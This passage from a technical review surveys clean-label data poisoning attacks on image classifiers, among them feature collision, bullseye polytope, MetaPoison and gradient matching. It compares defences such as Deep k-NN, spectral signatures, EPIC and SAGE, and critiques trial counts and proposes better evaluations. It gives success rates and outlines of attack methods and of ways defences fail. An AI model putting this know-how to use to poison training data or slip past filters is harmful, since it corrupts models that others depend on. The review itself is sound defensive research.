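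| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Data augmentation, which here meant cropping and flipping the training images, weakened both attacks. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had a less consistent effect. Adam adapts the step size for each weight, while SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses the same step size for all of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. The convex polytope results fit that conclusion, but feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam once the victim used augmentation. That difference is small enough to be chance. Feature collision's fall from 92% to 51% therefore seems to come from augmentation, or from the rescaling of pixel values that the researchers added at the same time.

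Changing the architecture had a larger effect. Feature collision worked on the small AlexNet but almost never on ResNet-18, a more accurate and more widely used network. Geiping and colleagues found a similar pattern in training from scratch when they used other attacks' objectives in their own procedure. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 79% on a six-layer network to 4% on ResNet-18, and feature collision's fell from 53% to 1%. Gradient matching succeeded in 86% of trials on the six-layer network and 90% on ResNet-18. The perturbation bound was 32 for the six-layer network and 16 for ResNet-18, so depth may not be the only cause of the differences.

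Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised experiments that fine-tune a network on its own pre-training images, but removing this overlap did not always protect the victim. With an extractor trained on CIFAR-100, the success rate of feature collision fell to 16%, but that of convex polytope rose to 100%. The criticism also applies less to the original convex polytope experiment than to the recreation, because Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for both stages but kept the 500 fine-tuning images out of pre-training.

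### Attacks designed for training from scratch

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reported the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attack program runs two training steps on data that includes the poisons, checks how close the network is to giving the target the attacker's label, and adjusts the poisons' pixels to bring it closer. Poisons made on one network would overfit to its weights, so the program averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. When a network reaches the last stage, the program restarts it from new random weights.

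With 1% of the data poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the architecture and pair of classes. Each rate came from 60 networks, six for each of ten targets. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Huang and colleagues allowed slight colour shifts on top of a perturbation bound of 8, and their victim networks were trained without cropping or flipping images by default. Adding augmentation lowered the success rate somewhat. Geiping and colleagues later compared attacks on ResNet-18 with augmentation, and MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of trials and gradient matching in 90%.

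Gradient matching also works better with more varied substitutes. Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark themselves and got an average success rate of 29.67% with a single ResNet-18. With six substitutes, two of each victim architecture, the average rose to 40.67%. Almost all of the gain came from VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%. The attack can therefore succeed more often than the benchmark's 26%, even at a bound of 8.

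Newer results on CIFAR-10 are higher still. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.94% for gradient matching against ResNet-18. They targeted 100 aeroplane photographs, tried all nine wrong labels for each and trained eight networks per attack. This rate is closer to the 90% that Geiping and colleagues found at a bound of 16 than to the 45% at a bound of 8.

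On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues report that gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a bound of 8 and 0.05% of the images poisoned. This budget is large relative to a single class, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Poisoning 0.05% of the dataset means poisoning as many images as there are in half of an average class, and the 0.1% they used in other tests equals a whole class.

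An attacker may struggle to control that much of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled one such source could poison about 1% of a ten-class dataset, but only about 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues showed that poisons can instead come from every class. Their attack then gave the target the chosen label 40–50% of the time, but they had to poison a tenth of the whole dataset.

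Much smaller budgets can be enough on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack dog photographs with 50 poisons among 50,000 images. The 50 poisons equalled 1% of the base class. The attack succeeded in 26% of trials on the dogs that clean networks classified most reliably and in 66% on those they classified least reliably.

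## The defences when the whole network is trained

Most of the filters described so far need a feature extractor trained without the poisons. A victim who trains from scratch has only the suspect images, so the features must come from a network trained on those images or from an outside source.

### Where the features come from

The usual defence is to train a network on all the data, use its features to pick out suspicious images, delete them and train a second network on the rest. This can be slow. When Yang and colleagues timed it on one graphics processor, ordinary training took 15 minutes and training with Deep k-NN took almost two and a half hours.

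A more serious problem is that the first network has already learned from the poisons. In their 2021 study of training against poisons, Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of an undefended network trained from scratch on gradient matching poisons. The poisons gathered on the opposite side of the feature space instead of colliding with the target, and the target itself had moved. In the frog example, most of a poison's neighbours in such a network might be ships, so a defence that counts neighbours would keep the poison.

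The result may also depend on when the victim extracts the features. Yang and colleagues found that the poisons responsible for an attack could be inside their own class, inside the target's class or at the boundary between the two, depending on how far training had progressed.

An extractor trained on other data avoids both problems. For SAGE, Han and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100 in about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images then took four minutes. But the outside data has to resemble the suspect data, and they warn that their extractor may work less well on medical images.

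EPIC avoids the problem by working during training. De Gaspari and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their characteristic-vector filter could also run in repeated rounds during training, but they left this to future work.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Tests of from-scratch training often include these two backdoor filters. Both rely on the poisons in a class sharing a trait that clean images lack.

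For each class, spectral signatures subtracts the average feature vector m from every image's features and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. It then gives each image the score

(v · (φ(x) − m))²

and removes the images with the highest scores. The victim has to choose how many to remove. Geiping and colleagues set this to 1.5 times the true number of poisons.

Suppose a share α of the ships are poisons, packed closely together at a distance D from the average clean ship. The class average is then αD from the average clean ship and (1 − α)D from the poisons. If v points towards the poisons, a typical clean ship scores α²D² and a typical poison scores (1 − α)²D². When a tenth of the ships are poisons, these scores are 0.01D² and 0.81D², so the poisons are easy to find.

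But v may not point towards the poisons, because clean ships also vary. The poisons add α(1 − α)D² to the variance in their direction. If clean ships vary mainly in some other direction, with standard deviation s, then v points towards the poisons only if α(1 − α)D² is greater than about s². This means D has to be more than about 3.3s when a tenth of the ships are poisons, and about 10s when a hundredth are.

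*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier filters of this kind for needing a large share of corrupted data to work. Its filter estimates the average and spread of each class in a way that a few poisons can't easily distort, then rescales the features so that ordinary variation between images no longer hides the poisons.

Spectral signatures also work poorly when there are too many poisons. At α = 0.5, clean ships and poisons have the same score. Geiping and colleagues tested a backdoor attack that put a small patch on 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, which is half of one class. Spectral signatures reduced the attack's success rate only from 69.9% to 68.6%, and accuracy fell from 91.8% to 77.3%. If the filter removed 1.5 times the number of poisons from every class, it deleted three quarters of the dataset, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

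Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The version that Han and colleagues tested splits each class into two clusters by the features that enter the last layer and flags the smaller cluster as poison. The victim doesn't have to guess the number of poisons, but clean classes lose images too, because clustering can split any class in two.

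Both filters did well against bullseye polytope in transfer learning, but gradient matching poisons don't have to gather around the target.

### Filters against gradient matching

The *Witches' Brew* paper tested two kinds of defence against gradient matching. One was a filter that removes outliers in feature space. The attacker had altered 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 40% of the base class, by up to 16. Over six runs, the filter caught an average of 248 poisons when it removed 500 images from that class, compared with the 200 expected from random removal. When it removed 1,000, it caught an average of 467, compared with an expected 400.

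That was a hard test for the filter, because with 40% of the class poisoned, the centre of the class is almost as far from the clean images as from the poisons. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how the filter performs at the usual budget, in which a tenth of the class is poison.

The other defence was DP-SGD, with clipping applied to whole batches. With 1% of the data poisoned, enough noise weakened the attack, but reducing its success rate below 15% also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the lost success by adding similar noise while making the poisons.

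Yang and colleagues later compared more defences on 100 published sets of gradient matching poisons, with a perturbation bound of 8. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 40 or 200 passes through the data. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy.

| Defence | 40 passes | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 92.5% | 45% / 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% / 91.9% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17% / 90.1% | 10% / 93.0% |
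| Activation clustering | 9% / 84.2% | 11% / 90.9% |
| DP-SGD | 2% / 70.3% | 2% / 80.7% |
| EPIC, a tenth of images as medoids | 2.7% / 90.9% | 2.3% / 92.5% |

Deep k-NN made so little difference that it may be due to chance. Spectral signatures and activation clustering did better than would be expected from the *Witches' Brew* result, particularly in the longer training, where each stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. EPIC stopped almost all of them and reduced accuracy less than activation clustering or DP-SGD did.

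### The SAGE comparison

The SAGE study, from October 2026, compares five defences in both transfer learning and training from scratch.

With SAGE's usual 20 clean examples and two poisons, the rule for removing an image comes down to a gap in similarity. If an image has similarity s_p to both poisons and s_c to all the clean images, SAGE removes it when

2 exp(τs_p) ≥ 20 exp(τs_c), or s_p − s_c ≥ ln(10)/τ

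Han and colleagues give two values of τ, 13.0 and 3.5, for what appears to be the same extractor. The required difference in cosine similarity is 0.18 when τ is 13.0 and 0.65 when τ is 3.5.

The other four defences were as follows:

- **Deep k-NN** used k = 5,000, the number of images per class.
- **EPIC** removed images with isolated gradients during training.
- **Meta-Sift**, by Zeng and colleagues, ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. It uses the idea that a network trained only on clean images should have a high loss on corrupted ones. Its purpose is to select a small clean set, but Han and colleagues used the ranking in reverse and deleted the 1,000 lowest-ranked images.
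- **Confusion Training** trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the network would normally learn about each class. Any images it can still fit are suspicious, because they may contain a trigger that identifies their label.

Each test on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18, 500 poisons among 50,000 images and 20 sets of poisons. The tables give ranges across perturbation bounds of 8, 16 and 22. In linear transfer learning, the attacker had the victim's extractor:

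| Defence | Feature collision success | Bullseye polytope success | Feature collision poisons found | Bullseye poisons found | Images removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15–35% | 95–100% | – | – | – | 94.6% |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 490–497 | 496–500 | 769–995 | 92.6–94.3% |
| Deep k-NN | 0–10% | 0–20% | 34–115 | 65–219 | 221–406 | 93.9–94.8% |
| EPIC | 0% | 0–15% | 374–454 | 427–481 | 9,190–9,290 | 94.6–94.7% |
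| Meta-Sift | 15–35% | 25–40% | 30–42 | 70–105 | 1,000 | 91.6–92.6% |
| Confusion Training | 5–20% | 25–70% | – | – | – | 93.3–95.0% |

In training from scratch, the attack was gradient matching, and the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its weights:

| Defence | Attack success | Poisons found | Images removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75–100% | – | – | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 0–5% | 480–496 | 827–897 | 89.8–90.3% |
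| Deep k-NN | 5–10% | 19–56 | 205–242 | 89.7–90.1% |
| EPIC | 5–10% | 57–60 | 19,405–20,174 | 87.9–88.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 20–60% | 24–59 | 1,000 | 88.4–89.5% |
| Confusion Training | 10–15% | – | – | 90.4–91.2% |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons in both settings and removed less than 2% of the dataset. But with 20 trials per setting, the differences in attack success between SAGE, Deep k-NN and EPIC are mostly too small to rank the three defences.

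In transfer learning, EPIC deleted over 9,000 images without lowering accuracy, probably because a last layer can learn from far fewer than 50,000 images. A smaller dataset doesn't have images to spare. De Gaspari and colleagues also used a frozen extractor, but tested EPIC on 500 CIFAR-10 images. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to between 70% and 74% when a tenth of the images were medoids, and to 33% or less when three tenths were.

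Deep k-NN stopped most bullseye attacks, although it often missed most of the poisons. This may be because a bullseye attack needs about 90% of its poisons to succeed, as Yang and colleagues found. If the same was true here, losing 65 of 500 poisons could be enough to make an attack fail.

The number of poisons found is even harder to interpret in training from scratch. At a bound of 8, EPIC deleted about 39% of the images but only 58 poisons, whereas deleting the same share at random would have removed about 194. EPIC could still stop the attack while leaving most of the poisons in place if the attack depends on only about 8% of them, or 40 in 500, as Yang and colleagues found for gradient matching.

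Han and colleagues also trained VGG16 from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, with 250 bullseye polytope poisons among 100,000 images and a bound of 8. SAGE found only 126 poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, a difference of four trials in 20. EPIC removed about 40,000 images and left the success rate at 30%. Yang and colleagues had earlier tested EPIC against the same kind of attack and found that it cut the success rate from 40% to zero, but they used only ten sets of poisons.

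The other four attacks in the study were backdoors that each altered a tenth of one class, and the networks were again trained from scratch. Without a defence, all four attacks succeeded around 90% of the time or more. SAGE reduced the success rate to 13% for Narcissus and to between 27% and 46% for three versions of Wicked Oddities. Activation clustering reduced Narcissus's success rate further, to 4%, but the other three attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time. SPECTRE and Confusion Training also did slightly better than SAGE against Narcissus but worse against the rest. Only FLARE, a filter that combines features from all the hidden layers, brought every attack below 11%, but the networks trained with it were only 46–55% accurate.

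### Choosing the verified images

SAGE depends on which clean images the expert verifies. With two from each class, it removed about 180 to 220 clean images in the experiment that varied the verified set. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random, it removed 1,500 to 2,200. (The main results imply higher figures for the balanced set, between 347 and 505 for the same three attacks at a bound of 8.)

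The scoring rule may explain why balance matters. The two known poisons are altered ships, so if the verified set has no clean ships, the poisons may be the closest examples to an ordinary ship, and SAGE may remove that ship. A random sample of 20 clean images from the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset has about a 15% chance of containing no ships. A balanced set of 20 includes two clean ships, which other ships can match instead.

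The expert could also mistake a poison for a clean ship. A tenth of the ships are poisons, so if inspection is no better than chance, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one of the two "clean" ships is a poison. Such a mistake would lower the scores of the remaining poisons. Zeng and colleagues found that other defences that start from a supposedly clean set failed even when less than 1% of that set was poison. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with such a mistake.

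### Why Deep k-NN found fewer feature collision poisons

In 2019, Peri and colleagues reported that Deep k-NN found 799 of 800 feature collision poisons. In the SAGE study, it found on average only 34, 85 and 115 of 500 poisons at bounds of 8, 16 and 22. The choice of k doesn't explain the difference, because 500 poisons require a k of at least 999 and Han and colleagues used 5,000.

One likely cause is the limit on pixel changes. Peri and colleagues used watermarked poisons with a penalty instead of a hard bound, so the poisons could move very close to the target in feature space. De Gaspari and colleagues note that the penalty alone can't guarantee the poisons still look clean. Under a hard bound, an altered ship may move only part of the way towards the frogs, and most of its neighbours may still be ships. Deep k-NN found more poisons as the bound increased, which supports this explanation.

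The attack itself was also weaker. With no defence, feature collision succeeded in only 3, 5 and 7 of the 20 trials at the three bounds. Yang and colleagues kept the softer penalty in their own tests because they expected a bound of 8 to make the attack much less effective. With that penalty, the attack succeeded in 40% of their 20 trials.

Peri and colleagues also included only sets of poisons that had worked without a defence, whereas Han and colleagues averaged over all 20 sets. Poisons from failed attacks may have stayed within the ship class in feature space, where a neighbour count would not detect them.

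This difference in counting can't be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues give the standard deviation as well as the mean of the number of poisons found, which limits how unusual any group of trials can be. If n trials have standard deviation S, the average of any m of them can differ from the overall mean by at most

S√((n − m)/m)

At a bound of 22, the mean was 115.2, the standard deviation was 92.5 and seven attacks succeeded. The average for those seven is therefore at most 115.2 + 92.5 × √(13/7), or about 241. The same calculation gives limits of about 205 at a bound of 16 and 114 at a bound of 8. Even in the successful attacks, Deep k-NN must have missed more than half of the poisons on average.

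The experiments differed in other ways that could matter. Peri and colleagues used 50 poisons per attack and a small AlexNet, while Han and colleagues used 500 and a ResNet-18. Each poison in the later study could therefore have up to 499 others among its neighbours.

On average, SAGE found at least 490 of the same 500 feature collision poisons, even though most were not surrounded by images of the target's class. The poisons must therefore have shared something that SAGE's extractor could detect. They may share faint traces of the target, since all of them were altered to resemble the same one.

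### Whether filtering stopped the from-scratch attacks

Deep k-NN's results when the network is trained from scratch are hard to explain by filtering alone. At a perturbation bound of 8, it removed only 205 of 50,000 images, including 19 of the 500 poisons, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%.

Losing 0.4% of the images should barely affect accuracy. When Yang and colleagues used Deep k-NN before training from scratch, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. In the SAGE study, the drop in accuracy depended little on how much data a defence removed. At a bound of 8, EPIC deleted almost 95 times as many images as Deep k-NN, but its accuracy was only 1.9 points lower.

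The Tiny ImageNet results show the same problem. Deep k-NN removed 220 of 100,000 images, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%. SAGE removed 187 images, and accuracy rose slightly to 61.7%. The 33 extra images that Deep k-NN removed can't plausibly account for the 5.9-point difference in accuracy.

Han and colleagues may therefore have trained some of the defended networks differently from the undefended ones, perhaps for fewer passes through the data. Their backdoor tests fit this explanation. They say they trained every network in those tests by the same procedure, and SAGE never lowered accuracy by more than 2.4 points, compared with about 5 points in the gradient matching tests.

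A change in training could also have weakened the attack, since gradient matching succeeds less often after fewer passes.

Different training probably isn't the only reason the attacks failed. At a bound of 22, Meta-Sift and Deep k-NN found almost the same number of poisons, 59 and 56, but the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with Meta-Sift and in only one of 20 with Deep k-NN. That gap is too large to be due to chance. If both sets of networks trained the same way, Deep k-NN must have removed poisons that mattered more to the attack.

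This is possible if the attack needs only about 40 of the 500 poisons. A filter that removes 19 poisons could remove many of those 40, especially if the most effective poisons look most like the target's class to the network. But Yang and colleagues ran Deep k-NN on the same kind of attack at a bound of 8, and it reduced the success rate only from 25% to 21%.

Discarding training images at random seems to do little to stop the attack. In an ImageNet test from the *Witches' Brew* paper, the victim trained on a random half of the data, clean and poisoned images alike, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. When the victim kept only 30% of the data, the attack still succeeded in three of five.

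A random-removal control, like the one Peri and colleagues used in 2019, would settle the question. Han and colleagues could delete 205 images at random, about two of which would be poisons, and then train exactly as they did after using Deep k-NN. If accuracy still fell to about 90% and attack success to about 10%, the training would be responsible, not the filter. If the attack again succeeded 75% of the time, the drop in attack success would be due to Deep k-NN's choice of images. The attack success rates measured with SAGE need the same check, although SAGE also found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, which is separate evidence that it works.

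## What the evaluations have not tested

Researchers have tested most of these defences when victims retrain only the last layer and when they train from scratch. They have rarely tested these defences on classes of unequal size or against an attacker who knows about the defence.

The table gives the first author of at least one study for each test, with a year where two studies share a first author. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far ran the test. A question mark means it is uncertain whether anyone has run it, or whether a known test fits the column.

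| Defence | Linear transfer | End-to-end fine-tuning | From scratch | Imbalanced classes | Adaptive attacker | Large modern pre-trained extractor | Data other than natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Peri, Han | Peri | Yang, Han | Peri, small target's class only | – | ? | ? |
| Class-centre distance | Peri, Aghakhani | Peri | Geiping 2020 | – | – | ? | ? |
| Characteristic vectors | De Gaspari | – | – | – | – | ? | ? |
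| SAGE | Han | – | Han | – | – | ? | ? |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Geiping 2021 | – | Yang | Lin, backdoors only | – | ? | Lin, digits, backdoors only |
| EPIC | Yang, Han | Yang | Yang, Han | – | – | ? | ? |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Peri, Geiping 2021 | – | Liu | – | ? | ? | ? |
| Training against poisons | Geiping 2021 | Geiping 2021 | Geiping 2021 | – | Geiping 2021 | ? | ? |
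| Mixing images | ? | ? | Borgnia 2020 | – | Borgnia 2020 | ? | ? |
| DP-SGD | Geiping 2021 | ? | Yang, Borgnia 2021 | – | Borgnia 2021 | ? | Hong 2020, shopping records |
| Friendly noise | Liu | Bhat | Liu | – | Liu, backdoor only | ? | ? |
| Purification | Bhat | Bhat, Branch | Bhat, Branch | – | – | ? | ? |
| Diffusion denoising | Hong 2024 | ? | Hong 2024 | – | Proof, tiny changes only | ? | ? |
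| Deep partition aggregation | – | – | Levine | Lin, size of guarantee only | Proof, few images only | ? | Levine, digits |

Of the three training settings, fine-tuning has the most dashes, and results from the other two are only weak evidence about it.

The extractors in these tests are small by current standards. ResNet-18, the most common, has about 11 million weights, and the researchers usually trained it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A victim today might download a network trained on hundreds of millions of images. Its features might separate altered ships from real frogs more cleanly, or give the attacker more to exploit. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network trained on ImageNet, but they tested no defence on it.

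There is little evidence from data other than images. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) reports a defence that kept attack success low when many vehicles trained a shared model on numerical records. However, the attacker also altered the test records, so the attack is closer to a backdoor. Han and colleagues say that using SAGE on non-image data would need separate tests.

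### What an average hides

Most defence tests report one attack success rate, averaged over randomly chosen targets. Xu and colleagues measured how much success rates can vary within such an average. In their tests, gradient matching on aeroplane photographs averaged 78.94% success over 900 pairs of target and label, with eight trials for each pair.

Few pairs were close to that average. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 528 pairs (58.67%) and in less than 40% of trials for 157 pairs (17.44%). The other 215 pairs fell in between.

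A small random sample can be unusually easy or hard to poison by chance. If 17.44% of pairs are hard to poison, a sample of 20 has an 11% chance of including at most one hard pair and a 12% chance of including six or more. Two studies that each use 20 targets may report different attack success rates for this reason alone.

Two defences with the same average attack success rate can also protect different targets. Suppose half the targets are easy, with attacks succeeding 100% of the time when there is no defence, and half are hard, with attacks succeeding 40% of the time. Defence A lowers these rates to 60% and 0%, while defence B lowers both to 30%. Both defences reduce the average from 70% to 30%, but an attacker who can pick an easy target will succeed twice as often against A as against B.

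The attacker's choice of label also affects how often an attack succeeds. For ship photographs, gradient matching succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. Peri and colleagues' imbalance experiment and all of De Gaspari and colleagues' tests used only one combination, frogs misclassified as ships.

### Measuring how hard a target is to poison

Xu and colleagues propose four measures that a researcher can calculate without running an attack. Their main one, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), records how often clean networks classify an image correctly during training:

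EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[network m is right after pass n]

M is the number of networks, each trained from different random weights, and N is the number of passes through the data. The bracket counts as 1 if the network is right and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, M was 100 and N was 40, so a frog photograph classified correctly 3,600 times out of 4,000 would have an EPA of 0.9.

The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during training is already close to a decision boundary, so a few poisons can push it across. Among aeroplane photographs, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The pattern was similar in linear transfer learning, where bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA ones.

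A larger poison budget didn't close the gap between high-EPA and low-EPA targets. In a test with ten images in each group, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the attack's success rate on high-EPA targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%. On low-EPA targets, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

The finished network's confidence is not a good substitute for EPA. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues chose aeroplane images that the finished network classified with almost total confidence but whose EPA averaged about 0.92. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of them, compared with 46.8% of aeroplane images whose EPA averaged above 0.99.

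EPA separates extreme cases better than it ranks ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Attacks should succeed less often on high-EPA targets, but in one test on TinyImageNet, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of them and on 25% of low-EPA targets. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class are too few for stable predictions during training.

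EPA requires the image's true label. The dominant prediction score avoids this by recording how often the networks predict their most common label for the image, but an image they consistently get wrong also scores highly.

The other two measures take the attacker's label into account. The poisoning distance, δ, starts from a clean network and finds the smallest single step that makes it give the target that label:

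δ = the smallest η > 0 for which weights θ − η∇L(t, "ship"; θ) classify t as a ship

A short distance to the shifted weights suggests an easy attack. The budget bound, τ, then estimates the smallest share of poisons that could keep the network at those weights. Training settles where the gradients cancel out, so the poisons' gradients have to offset those of the clean images. A real attack may need a much larger share than this minimum.

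Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest labels for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each of the two measures ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes.

### A defence test sorted by difficulty

Xu and colleagues tested no defences, but their measures suggest how such a test could work:

1. Train clean networks and calculate the EPA of every possible target. By the timings of Yang and colleagues, 100 networks trained for 40 passes would take about 25 hours on one graphics processor, and other researchers could reuse the results.
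2. Exclude targets that clean networks already misclassify.
3. Divide the remaining targets into groups by EPA and draw the same number from each. Use δ to choose both an easy and a hard label for each target.
4. Run every defence on the same sets of poisons, and report attack success with and without the defence for each group.

The exclusion in step 2 matters because a network can give a target the attacker's label without any poisoning. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, clean networks did so in 1,135 of 9,000 pairs. Defences can create more such cases by lowering accuracy, so the test should also apply each defence to clean data and record which label the target receives. Otherwise, a target that receives a label that is neither correct nor the attacker's would count as a success for the defence, even though the network still misclassifies it.

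Xu and colleagues advise people who evaluate attacks to report results on the hardest targets. For a defence, the easiest targets are a more demanding test, because the attack nearly always works on them when there is no defence. It is unknown whether they remain the easiest targets once a defence has changed the training.

### What the trial counts can show

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

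p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no successful attack | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Most of the zero attack success rates reported for SAGE and for training against poisons come from 20 trials, so each is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14% (one-sided 95% bound). One success in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 22%, by the same bound.

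A defence with a perfect score in a small test may still fail on some poisons. Peri and colleagues found that Deep k-NN stopped all 16 sets of feature collision poisons, but a defence with a true success rate of 83% would do the same 5% of the time. Deep k-NN also stopped all 102 sets of convex polytope poisons. If each set counts as one independent trial, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 97% for its success rate.

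Published error margins can make a result of zero successes look more certain than it is. Geiping and colleagues report a standard error of 5.59 percentage points for no successes in 20 trials. The formula in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark would give 11.2 points, because it uses a success rate of one half when there are fewer than five successes or failures.

Comparing two defences takes more trials than testing one. If each defence faces 20 attacks and one stops them all, the other must let at least five through for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% attack success rate from a 10% rate, a study would need about 430 trials per defence. Twenty trials per defence are enough to detect only large differences, such as 10% against 50%.

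Trials must also be independent. Training eight networks on the same poisons measures how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they vary between targets. In the extreme case where the target alone determines the outcome, ten targets with eight networks each provide ten independent observations, not 80. If all 80 attacks succeeded, the lower bound on the true success rate would then be 74% rather than 96%. Because Xu and colleagues' targets differed so much, adding new targets is usually a better use of computing time than retraining on old ones.

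### Attackers who know the defence

Every defence relies on an assumption about the attack, and an adaptive test checks whether that assumption holds when the attacker knows about it. Schwarzschild and colleagues called adaptive attacks "relatively unexplored" in 2021, and many defences still have not been tested this way.

The filters rely on poisons differing measurably from clean images. Deep k-NN relies on poisons lying among images of the target's class. Peri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their results show the need for more adaptive attacks. De Gaspari and colleagues assume that poisons resemble the target's class at several depths of the network.

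EPIC assumes that the gradients of effective poisons become isolated. Yang and colleagues discuss attackers who know this but report no test.

SAGE assumes that undiscovered poisons resemble the ones an expert has already found. Han and colleagues argue that an attacker would have trouble preparing for SAGE without knowing its extractor or the verified images. They make no claim about an attacker who knows the verified images, and they leave adaptive tests to future work.

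Purification works only if the attacker's pixel changes don't survive when the image is rebuilt. Neither Bhat and colleagues nor Branch and colleagues tested an attack designed to get past a purifier. The guarantees of certified defences hold for any method of attack, but only up to a stated attack size.

Defences that change how a model is trained assume that poisons prepared for one kind of training won't work under another. Researchers have tested this assumption more often, and the results vary. Attack success rose sharply when Borgnia and colleagues adapted the attack to most of their mixing methods. Geiping and colleagues' training against poisons held up much better, and one further adaptation they tried made the attack weaker. A different adaptation might still succeed, though, and the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks on it.

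Independent tests are worth having because some earlier defences failed against later attacks. Peri and colleagues recall that many defences against evasion attacks seemed to work because they hid the gradients that attackers used. In 2018, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of most of these defences to nearly zero. *ECLIPSE* (2024) reports that researchers proposed adversarial training against clean-label attacks that aim to lower a network's overall accuracy, but later attacks overcame it. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also call for adaptive tests of backdoor defences.

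### The missing imbalance experiment

Peri and colleagues shrank only the target's class, kept k at 100 and used five poisons. A fuller experiment would shrink the target's class, the base class or both, and compare the results with those from balanced classes.

In their set-up, a normal class has 50 images and a small one could have ten. Five poisons would be a tenth of a normal base class but half of a small one. The experiment therefore needs two versions, one with a fixed number of poisons and one where the poisons are a fixed share of the base class. The second version would work better with more data, since a tenth of a ten-image class is only one poison.

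An evaluation should test values of k at which the neighbour count is expected to change. With p poisons, n images in the small class and N in the largest, useful values are 2p − 1, 2n − 1, N and 2N, which are 9, 19, 50 and 100 in the example.

Large values of k can make the filter look better than it is. If the training set has only ten ships and k = 100, each ship has at most nine ship neighbours. At least 91 neighbours come from the other nine classes, so at least one of those classes has 11 or more. The filter therefore deletes every ship, clean or poisoned. The attack would probably fail, but the network would have no ships to learn from. Overall accuracy on a balanced test set could fall by at most ten percentage points, so the experiment should report accuracy and deletions for each class separately.

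Several controls would help to explain the results:

- Random removal should delete as many images from each class as the filter did. Deleting the same total at random from the whole dataset would mostly spare the small classes.
- Copying the small classes without filtering would show whether the extra copies protect the target by themselves.
- Filtering with the copies but training without them would separate their effect on the neighbour count from their effect on training.
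- An undefended run for each combination of class sizes would show how strong the attack is to begin with. The backdoor results in *Wicked Oddities* suggest that attacks may weaken when the base class is small.

The experiment should cover all three training settings, with bullseye polytope attacks for linear transfer and fine-tuning, and gradient matching attacks for training from scratch. For training from scratch, the filter could take its features from a network trained on other data or from one trained on the suspect images. Testing both would show whether a failure comes from the class sizes or from poisoned features.

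Lin and colleagues also used a pattern in which class sizes fall exponentially from largest to smallest. This pattern would extend the test beyond two classes. Because reducing class sizes also shrinks the whole dataset, a balanced dataset of the same total size would be a useful comparison.

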